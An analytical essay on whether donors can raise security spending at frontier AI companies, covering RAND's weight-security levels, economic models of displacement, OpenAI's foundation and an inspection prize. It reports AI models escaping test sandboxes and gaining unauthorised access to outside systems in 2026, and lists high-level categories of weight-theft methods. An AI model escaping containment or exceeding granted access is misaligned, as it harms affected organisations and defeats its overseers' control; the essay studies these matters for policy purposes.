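# Whether philanthropic money can buy security at frontier AI companies

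## Who pays for security at AI companies, and what a donor could add

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Security at these companies means protecting the models, and the knowledge of how to build them, from thieves and saboteurs. Thieves would usually most like to have the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them can run the model. Criminals have reasons to want the weights, as do foreign intelligence services, military units and the groups that work for them, which are together called state attackers.

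Frontier AI companies pay for most of their own security as a business expense, and defence against foreign spies is arguably a job for governments. Some foundations, funds and individual donors have nevertheless tried to improve security at these companies, because the theft of a powerful model could hurt people with no connection to the company. Whether a gift helps depends on what the company, its rivals and the government would have done without it.

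### What needs protecting, and from whom

The usual reference on theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) published after interviewing security experts. The report concentrates on weights because they combine the expensive inputs to a model, which are data, algorithms and computing power. The computing power alone reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and some computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because copying terabytes of data out of a network is easy to notice and most staff can use a model through an interface that doesn't give them access to the weights.

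Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safety training. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on Anthropic's security team, described a test of this in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), the write-up of a talk he gave that February. His group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released.

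Algorithmic secrets, the methods that make one company's training better than another's, are harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that they are found in source code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and that a thief can sometimes learn one from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read details of projects unrelated to their own work (published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, 2026). OpenAI responded that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls.

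Security must also protect the integrity of the model, since an attacker who can alter weights or training data may prefer to change how the model behaves rather than steal it. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft as threats to plan for, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines the company's security goal in nearly the same terms. Another concern arose in the summer of 2026. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it must now also guard against its own models hacking their way out of its systems, and against outsiders using AI models to attack it.

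RAND's researchers counted 38 ways to get at weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others need the standing resources of a state, and RAND cites estimates that North Korea alone spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each class, which is the protection a system needs against it. The wording below draws on Ladish and Nevo's plain-language descriptions.

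| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An individual trying attacks at random |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Ransomware, mass phishing |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Lapsus$, the hacking group that stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft |
| SL4 | Most state operations with moderate resources | A less capable state, or a leading one with the company far down its list |
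| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A leading intelligence service that badly wants this particular model |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* includes physical, insider and supply-chain security in its definition of SL5, as well as the security of computer networks. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes SL5 only as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. No one can promise more, since only a handful of governments could test that claim.

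Outsiders can only guess which level the companies have reached. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk put online by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave almost the same estimate, but added that a few of the most advanced companies might be doing some of the work for SL4. A break-in in July 2026 is consistent with those guesses but does not confirm them. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to get into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees, and from there into internal systems, including the shared code repository. Three people with a commercial AI model are a much weaker attacker than a state. But OpenAI says the repository does not hold its weights, and RAND's levels measure how well a company protects weights, so the break-in is weaker evidence about OpenAI's level than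 it looks.

### Why companies pay, and why they may pay too little

Frontier companies have a lot to lose from poor security. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) put the company's expected value above $1 trillion. The risks Anthropic listed include theft by states, state-sponsored groups and insiders, including people who might apply for jobs under a false identity. A donor would therefore not need to convince Anthropic of the danger.

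The doubt is about how much of the danger the company itself bears. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality, and Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants backdoors in an AI system and saves them for a war. The backdoors do not affect the company's profits in peacetime, so it has no financial reason to spend heavily on prevention. RAND's researchers make the same distinction between the commercial motive for securing models, which has always existed, and the public's interest, which grows with what a stolen model could do.

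*Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bears on how large the private loss from a theft by a state would be. It suggests that better security at AI companies could make things worse. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so each improvement in security makes it more attractive to invest and to race. But the post acknowledges a puzzle, which is that investors put $40 billion into OpenAI in a single round even though state actors can almost certainly steal from the leading companies already.

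One possible answer is that investors don't expect such a theft to cost them much, because an intelligence service that copies a model for its own use takes no customers away, though a state that passes the weights to a commercial rival might. This is conjecture, but if it is right, the argument that security fuels racing is much weaker, and the argument that companies underspend is somewhat stronger, because shareholders could tolerate the theft that most worries governments. The author also set aside misuse of stolen models, and conceded that anyone mainly worried about misuse has a much stronger case for security.

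Competition pushes the same way. Security takes time and staff as well as money, and Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in it puts itself at a disadvantage if the other leading companies do not follow. Some accounts from inside OpenAI support this. Reuters' sources said that staff raised security concerns with its leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The Greek outlet Enikos, in *OpenAI*, relayed a New York Times report that two employees had warned by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models closely enough during tests. According to the report, executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep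 to the release schedule.

Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and all of them describe OpenAI, which responds that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection. Anthropic's conduct suggests that it faces the same pressure. Anthropic says that it has slowed down internally, but that slowing the whole field requires coordination between government and industry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that it will not try to slow the field alone.

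Nevo also cites the companies' published commitments as evidence of underspending. When he wrote, DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI promised no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. But a company may do much more than it has promised.

Ladish combined the two arguments in his talk. He thought the companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and perhaps a few to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or AI division, and he called the result a tragedy of the commons because companies that pay for it fall behind those that don't. He said the estimate was not well calibrated, and it dates from February 2024, when budgets were much smaller. The argument doesn't depend on the exact fraction,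 since even a tenth would be hard for a company to spend if its competitors didn't.

### What moved company spending in 2026

There are few public figures on security spending. Ladish recalled that in 2022 Anthropic's security team consisted of him and one colleague, both part-time; by early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double. Anthropic's account of its security work in 2026 gives a number of engineers but no dollar figure.

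In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide push to improve security. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers out of model training, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work. The engineers cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, set the computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

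The incidents of that summer, in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, came too late to have prompted this work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cases. By then most of the reassigned teams had met their criteria. Anthropic gives other reasons for the April push: its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that older controls could not handle, and its infrastructure was growing faster than its defences.

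The incidents prompted a second round of security measures. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test and blocks the action before it runs. According to one unnamed source in the Reuters story, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure in August. OpenAI also paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that its new requirements slow its releases.

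Much of this second round went into containing models rather than preventing theft. Some measures do both. For example, weights are harder to steal from a cluster that cannot reach the internet. But a classifier that detects sandbox escapes does little against a bribed employee. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. In early November OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint" and raised its top reward to $172,000 for outsiders who report flaws, in a post that the Romanian agency Mediafax reproduced in *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026).

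Neither company names donors among the causes of its security spending. This is only weak evidence that donors had no influence, because a company has little reason to share the credit, and outside research may well have shaped what the engineers did once they were reassigned. But the spending followed events at the companies themselves, first a model worth stealing and then a public embarrassment. The sums are also large. Assuming an engineer costs Anthropic $500,000 a year, three months of work by 150 engineers comes to about $19 million, which the company covered by reassigning staff.

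### How a gift can displace a company's own money

Displacement occurs when a gift pays for something the recipient would have bought anyway, so total spending does not rise. A small model with hypothetical numbers shows when to expect it.

Suppose a company values security spending of *s* million dollars at 200·ln(*s*) million. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, so each extra million buys less than the one before. The company chooses *s* to make

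200·ln(*s*) − *s*

as large as possible. One more million is worth 200/*s* million to it, so it goes on spending until 200/*s* = 1, and stops at *s* = 200.

Now a donor gives the company 20 for ordinary security, such as staff laptops or network monitoring. The company chooses its own spending, *s*, to maximise 200·ln(*s* + 20) − *s*, which gives *s* + 20 = 200. It spends 180 of its own money, total security spending stays at 200, and the company has 20 left for other uses. It may spend that 20 on computing power for the next model, so a donor who worries about the pace of AI development could end up funding faster development.

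A free tool that makes every security dollar 10 per cent more effective has a different result. The company now maximises 200·ln(1.1·*s*) − *s*, which equals 200·ln(*s*) − *s* plus a constant, so the best choice of *s* doesn't change. The company still spends 200 and gets the protection that 220 would have bought before.

A law can change the company's stake, which is the 200 in front of the logarithm. If the law makes the company liable for some of the harm that a theft does to others, and its stake rises to 300, the company maximises 300·ln(*s*) − *s* and spends 300.

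If each dollar spent on security also costs the company 25 cents by weakening its position against rivals, the company maximises 200·ln(*s*) − 1.25·*s* and spends only 160. A rule that binds all the rivals equally removes the 25-cent loss, so spending returns to 200 even though no company's stake has changed.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the gift buys the same thing as the company's own money, so the company can cut its spending by the amount of the gift. If the donor paid for something on which the company would have spent nothing, such as early research on hardware for SL5, there would be no spending to cut. The second is that the company has all the cash it wants. A start-up that could afford only 150 would add the whole gift and reach 170. This exception does not apply to the largest companies. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading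 of the prospectus.

The free tool's good result depends partly on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If returns diminish more slowly (a square root in place of the logarithm, scaled so that the company again starts at 200), the company raises its spending to 220 and gets protection worth 242. But a company that wants only a fixed amount of protection, worth 200, cuts its spending to about 182 when given the tool and ends up no safer. The fixed target is the more worrying case, because a company that has publicly promised SL3 may aim no higher.

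The model assumes that someone enforces the law and that money buys security at a constant price throughout. If the real shortage is of experienced security engineers, an extra 20 million may do little more than move a few of them between employers.

### The money available, and the routes open to donors

Donors' money is small next to the companies'. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave roughly $9–15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security that year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is well placed to know because it is one of the largest funders in the field, but it was arguing for more donors and so had a reason to stress how little money there is. The figure covers everything from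 technical research to university scholarships, so company security can be only a part of it.

Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. All the donors in the field together give roughly 1 per cent of that, about $670 million a year. The same giving would have equalled 10 to 16 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was nearly $4.6 billion according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A gift that might have mattered to a security team in 2022 would now be very small relative to the company's revenue.

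Ladish's guess for SL5, a third of operating costs, makes the imbalance even larger. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026 (its revenue plus an operating loss of $693 million), so a third of a full year's costs at that rate would be more than $11 billion. The true cost is probably lower, because spending on computing has grown enormously since he made the guess and security spending need not grow as fast. But even a tenth of that $11 billion, at one company, would exceed everything donors give to AI safety and security.

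A donor who wants to change total spending on security at an AI company has to do something other than add to the company's security budget. Paying the company directly makes sense where the gift buys security the company would not buy itself, or comes with conditions that change the company's behaviour.

A donor could also fund shared goods, which every company can use once they exist, such as a published standard or a free tool. Each company gets only part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to pay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies, security vendors and others to share their findings and fixes, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Here too, a donor has to ask what would be produced without the donation. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI reported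 that its own grant programme had funded 28 outside research projects in two years. Anthropic has published containment practices for the organisations that test its models, and OpenAI already uses AI to sort almost all of its initial security alerts. A donor who funds a general-purpose security tool in 2026 may be competing with the companies' own products.

Donors can also pay to train security engineers or help them move into AI. This is useful when companies can't buy more security because there is nobody to hire. It fails if the same engineers would have taken the same jobs without help.

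Changing the law can increase what a company stands to lose from poor security, or reduce the competitive disadvantage of spending on security when rivals don't. Both lead the company to spend more of its own money on security. The donor pays only for the advocacy, which costs far less than the security spending it is meant to bring about but may achieve nothing.

The remaining option is to persuade the government to help protect AI companies. Ladish argues for this because companies cannot buy some of the protection they need. Hired testers are not allowed to plant a spy in a company or tamper with a supplier's software, so only a state can find out whether the company would withstand an attack by another state. Employment law limits how closely a company may screen applicants. And at some point, defending a data centre requires armed guards. Nevo wants the US government to build highly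 secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. A donor can pay people to work out such a plan and argue for it in Washington.

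## Money that reaches the companies directly: a grant, a foundation and a prize

### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy was directing, records the same terms.

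Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains why the funder made the grant. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and thought the money useful but secondary. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, did research at the frontier and employed some of the best people in the field. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit that description. The funder also thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks.

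That argument has held up well, though the evidence for it at the time was not fully independent. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which organisations mattered, and two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. The funder disclosed this, and also disclosed that both men shared a house with Karnofsky and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

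Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Security was not among the aims and comes up only in passing, in an account of an old disagreement. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents.

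This remark is mostly about publishing, which affects security because a company that releases its weights to everyone has no weights left to steal. If the board seat had moved OpenAI from openness to secrecy, it would have greatly improved security. However, Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI's newer statements already fitted the more cautious view, so the shift had begun before Karnofsky joined the board.

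Karnofsky's formal influence was one vote on a small board. When Elon Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed the remaining directors as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Karnofsky and Sam Altman. Before Karnofsky left in 2021, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis also left to found Anthropic, which would have made it awkward for him to keep his seat.

Open Philanthropy had sensibly planned to ask each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and to look more closely at the end of the three years. The grant's defenders say that the board seat led to changes, but that confidentiality prevents them from describing any. They may be right. Directors can rarely publish what they argued for, and even with the minutes it would be hard to separate one director's influence from everyone else's. But without a description of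 those changes, a donor can learn very little about whether to buy a seat elsewhere.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy gave up more than money for its seat. The grant was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined, yet by Hoffman's reckoning too small to mean much to OpenAI. He inferred that OpenAI must also be getting the public support of a leading safety funder. But young organisations routinely give board seats to their larger backers because they want a good relationship with them, so OpenAI could have agreed without getting that support in return. Hoffman was still right that a safety funder publicly supports any company whose board it joins, and it can't undo that support if the company later disappoints.

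### The charity that controls OpenAI

OpenAI's own nonprofit had a much stronger position than any outside donor because it controlled the business. It kept this control in a restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It announced an initial $25 billion of giving for health research and AI resilience, its term for technical work to protect society from the risks of AI.

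State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, not to block its plan. An earlier version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. In the spring of 2025, the signatories of an open letter described in *AISN #53* urged both attorneys general to investigate the proposal and protect the structures that put public benefit ahead of private gain. OpenAI dropped that version, but it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed, because Delaware's attorney general had already said she was reviewing the plan.

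The two states attached conditions to the final version, and several concern the Safety and Security Committee:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may observe.
- It can require the company to take safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
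- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' returns aside.

These powers are unusual. OpenAI has, at least on paper, a body that can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of the leading companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could do the same.

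The power to halt a release does little against theft or escapes, though. A thief can copy the weights of an unreleased model as easily as those of a released one, and has more reason to, since nobody can yet rent the unreleased model. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out during internal testing, and that one of them was not yet public. A ban on releasing that model would not have prevented the break-in. The committee's broader power to demand safeguards while a model is still internal is the useful one against both threats.

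OpenAI's pauses later that year, and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, were occasions for using those powers. Judging the Foundation requires knowing who made the decisions. If the committee imposed a pause that executives had opposed, then charitable control changed security at a frontier company, at almost no cost to the charity. If executives stopped training after a public embarrassment and then informed the committee, OpenAI would probably have paused without the Foundation. The pauses fit both accounts, and deciding between them would take a dated order from the committee, a letter to an attorney general or a director's testimony.

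Anthropic is a rough comparison. No charity controls it, although a separate trust helps choose its directors, and it also paused risky training environments that summer. The two companies' incidents were not identical, and Anthropic may simply be more cautious than OpenAI. But Anthropic's behaviour is a reason not to assume that the Foundation deserves credit for OpenAI's pauses.

#### Whether a shareholder will impose costs on its own company

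The obvious reason to doubt the Foundation is that almost all its wealth is OpenAI stock. At the October 2025 valuation, a decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion, more than forty times the 2017 grant. A committee that slows the company down also reduces the money the Foundation has for curing diseases.

The purely financial conflict is weaker than it looks, because the Foundation owns only about a quarter of the shares. In the earlier model of displacement, a company values *s* million dollars of security spending at 200·ln(*s*) million dollars, so it spends $200 million. Suppose that spending is worth another 100·ln(*s*) million dollars to people outside the company, who would suffer if someone stole its AI model. The best level for everyone combined maximises 300·ln(*s*) − *s*, and is $300 million.

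Now let the Foundation decide. It receives 26 per cent of the company's gains and losses, and it gives the outsiders' benefit some weight *w*, where 0 means that it ignores them and 1 means that it values a dollar to them as much as a dollar of its own. It chooses *s* to maximise

0.26·(200·ln(*s*) − *s*) + *w*·100·ln(*s*),

which gives *s* = (52 + 100·*w*)/0.26. With *w* at 0, spending stays at 200. With *w* at just 0.26, spending reaches 300, the best level for everyone together. With *w* at 1, the Foundation would order about 585, which is too much, because other shareholders would be paying 74 per cent of the bill. So a charity in this position needs only a modest concern for the public to make the company spend enough. Had it owned all the shares, it would have needed to value outsiders as highly as itself.

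The model represents the Foundation as one decision-maker with settled values, but the more serious doubt is about its directors. Nearly all of them also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. They hear most from executives and would have to live with the consequences of opposing them. OpenAI's history gives them some reason for caution. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its undisputed legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

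Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the 2025 terms were written with conflicts like this in mind. The directors have legal duties to the mission, which two attorneys general can enforce. Ordering better access controls is also a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and staff are unlikely to resign over it. This reply is reasonable for problems that reach the committee, but outside directors depend on people inside the company to report them. In the same index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that assesses dangerous capabilities. If executives can overrule the panel, the committee may hear about a dispute only after it is over, or not at all.

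### A prize for inspecting a rival

The third case, a prize, involves no control. In October 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was offering $5 million to $20 million for starting "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted" inspections between frontier AI companies. The inspections are meant to cover security risks that arise before a model's release. The Fund's examples are leaks from a lab and escapes from a sandbox, so the scheme covers theft as well as models escaping.

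Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, has promised at least $5 million. He will add up to $5 million more, giving one dollar for every two from other funders. The full $20 million therefore requires $10 million from others, so applicants can count on only $5 million.

杨's *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes the three parties to each inspection. An independent supervisor, which must be a non-governmental body with expertise in auditing AI, starts and leads the inspection and acts for the public. A rival frontier company works as the supervisor's contractor and contributes specialists, computing power and AI tools. The inspected company agrees to take part in order to improve its security and earn trust. If two companies inspect each other, each inspection counts separately and needs all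 three roles. The prize is for non-governmental bodies that start such inspections, so the likely winner is an auditor, though it could presumably pass some of the money to the rival company it hires.

The fund was still advertising the prize on its website in mid-November, about five weeks after the DoNews report. That is too soon to call the prize a failure, since lawyers at two competing companies could easily spend longer negotiating a confidentiality agreement.

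#### Too small to be a payment

The prize money is too small to persuade any executive at a frontier company to let a competitor's engineers examine the company's defences. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $20 million in under three hours, and the guaranteed $5 million in about forty minutes.

The same sum is large for an auditor. In its 2026 main round, the fund recommended that Tallinn give up to about $2.2 million, less than half the guaranteed part of the prize, to METR, one of the best-known nonprofit evaluators of AI models. Delaney writes in *AI safety prizes* that researchers outside the frontier companies respond more to cash prizes than people inside them do. Quite small sums can attract outsiders. A competition for new safety benchmarks drew nearly a hundred submissions with $250,000 in total prizes, according to *AISN #53*.

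An outsider can build a benchmark alone, however. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, has recommended philanthropically funded prizes for AI verification technology, which would also reward building something. An auditor who wants the inspection prize needs two companies to agree, which no amount of effort can guarantee.

#### What a small prize could still do

Whether the prize can still work depends on why companies do not already inspect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the security improvement from an inspection is worth $40 million to the inspected company and $80 million to its rival. The rival benefits because a theft or an escape at one company can hurt the others, by putting stolen technology in a competitor's hands or causing a political backlash against the whole industry. The outcome then depends on how much a company loses by being inspected, through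 staff time, delays and exposed secrets.

If the cost is $30 million, each company gains $10 million from being inspected even if its rival refuses. The inspections then need only an organiser, and a prize may well be enough to attract one.

If an inspection costs a company $100 million, a company that agrees to one alone loses $60 million. Paying it the entire $20 million prize would still leave it $40 million worse off. But if both companies agree, each gets $40 million from its own inspection and $80 million from the rival's, pays $100 million, and ends up $20 million ahead. The prize can therefore work as a fee for the auditor to broker a deal in which each company consents only if the other does.

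At a cost of $150 million, even a mutual inspection leaves each company $30 million worse off. Together they would need $60 million to break even, three times the largest possible prize. Only a law or a change of mind about the risks would get them to agree.

The prize seems designed for the middle case, but there each company would do better still if only its rival submitted to inspection, since it would then collect $80 million and pay nothing. Each company would therefore have little reason to trust the other's promise to go second. The supervisor would have to run both inspections at once, or in small matching steps, and be willing to announce who pulled out.

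The true costs are unknown, but one pilot suggests what they consist of. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial with Google DeepMind that the nonprofit auditor AVERI carried out without payment. The trial used secure hardware to let outsiders test a small Gemini model while Google kept the weights private. This added less than 5 per cent to the computing required. The main expense was staff time spent negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. A few million dollars can buy a lot of that work, which counts in favour of the prize. However, a company may agree to be inspected on terms that let outsiders see little. In this trial, Google's own services signed and checked the report meant to prove that the test had run correctly, and the partners published the method but not the model's score.

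#### Whether rivals make good inspectors

Medicine already uses a version of this idea. Laboratories accredited by the College of American Pathologists (CAP) send teams to inspect one another, and CAP's *Peer Inspections* presents this as useful to both sides. The inspectors are practising professionals who understand the daily work, and they take good ideas back to their own laboratories.

In AI the second advantage is a problem, because a method that a visiting engineer takes home from a rival may be the sort of algorithmic secret that the inspection was supposed to protect. RAND's researchers warned that a short conversation can be enough to leak one. Each visitor also adds to the insider risk. A supervisor could limit the damage by admitting only security staff, or by using the rival's AI tools and computing power without its people, but either restriction would remove some of the expertise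 that made the rival worth hiring. There are also only a handful of frontier companies, compared with thousands of medical laboratories, so a company that writes a harsh report knows who will inspect it next. Two companies might easily become lenient with each other, and an independent supervisor is the main protection against that.

Outside inspection meets a real need. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can't reliably check the companies' safety and security claims, and that independent auditors should examine them. Brundage has a stake in this because he works at AVERI, which hopes such audits will become normal, but few people outside the companies would dispute the problem he describes. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that outside testing achieves little if a company has no obligation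 to listen to the testers. A voluntary inspection also achieves little unless the findings go to somebody who can act on them, such as a board committee, an insurer or a regulator.

### Testing the three for displacement

The 2017 grant went into OpenAI's general budget and probably added little to it in the long run. OpenAI's founding backers had publicly pledged $1 billion, Open Philanthropy itself noted that OpenAI had significant other income, and by early 2018 OpenAI was looking for more funders. Without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have asked its existing backers for more or gone to investors before 2019.

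Frontier research depends partly on luck, and an extra $10 million a year may have paid for an experiment that OpenAI would otherwise have skipped. But most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was on advancing the state of the art, so any additional research the grant funded mainly sped up AI development, which is not what a donor who wanted security was looking for. To the extent that the grant replaced money OpenAI would have raised anyway, the donor gained only the board seat.

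The board seat probably depended on the grant, since OpenAI had no evident plan to give Open Philanthropy one for free. On that basis, the $30 million grant bought the seat for roughly $7.5 million for each year that Karnofsky served, which looks cheap in hindsight for a vote on the board of what became one of the most valuable companies in the world. No donor could repeat the purchase at a leading company today, when $30 million is less than 0.003 per cent of the value of a company worth over $1 trillion. A similar bargain might still exist at a young company that has not yet raised much money, if a donor could tell which one would become important.

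The OpenAI Foundation's control over the company works differently from a gift, because an order from the committee makes OpenAI spend its own money. But if the Foundation gave money for OpenAI's own security, that money could displace OpenAI's spending, and the other shareholders would get most of the saving. The Foundation's grants for AI resilience could have a milder effect of the same kind wherever they pay for tools or research that OpenAI would have needed anyway.

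They could also displace other donors. The $25 billion pledge is at least thirty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024, by Coefficient Giving's estimate. Much of the pledge is for health, but even a small part of it could convince smaller funders that the field no longer needs them. More of the scrutiny of OpenAI would then depend on money from OpenAI's shares.

Companies already pay for some security testing. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that after AI agents from three companies escaped their sandboxes in the summer of 2026, the cloud company Vercel put up $1 million for people who could break out of its own sandbox, with up to $50,000 for a single finding. A donor who funded a contest like that would be paying for something Vercel already funds. Companies are much less likely to budget for inspection by a rival,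 and the prize for that costs its funders nothing until somebody wins it.

The prize risks paying for inspections that would have happened anyway. AVERI had already worked with Google DeepMind for free. By December 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. If companies are opening up to independent evaluators under public pressure, an auditor could add one engineer borrowed from a rival to an inspection that was already going ahead and collect $5 million. A prize for "initiating" inspections is particularly exposed to this risk because it rewards starting an inspection. If the funders held back part of the money until the inspected company had fixed the problems the inspectors found, the prize would be harder to win, and the funders could show improvements at the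 company itself.

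## Research reports: RAND's study of model weights and what companies did with it

Donors can also pay people outside the companies to work out what good security consists of. The best-known result is *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report that set out the five security levels. Five of its six authors, including the lead author, Sella Nevo, worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. An interim version appeared in 2023, and Ladish was already grading companies by the levels in February 2024, three months before the final report.

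Any company can use a public report, so a donor who funds one can worry less about displacing a company's own spending than a donor who gives to a company directly. But companies can ignore a report, so the donor needs to know whether anyone acted on it.

### How the researchers arrived at the levels

The main source was interviews with experts. RAND (2024) lists 32 of them, though its conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. The rest were six government security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

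After defining the five classes of attacker, the researchers collected ways to steal weights. They kept a method if they found evidence that it had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. This left 38 methods in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing credentials
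- breaking the access control system
- going around the security system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers
- eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

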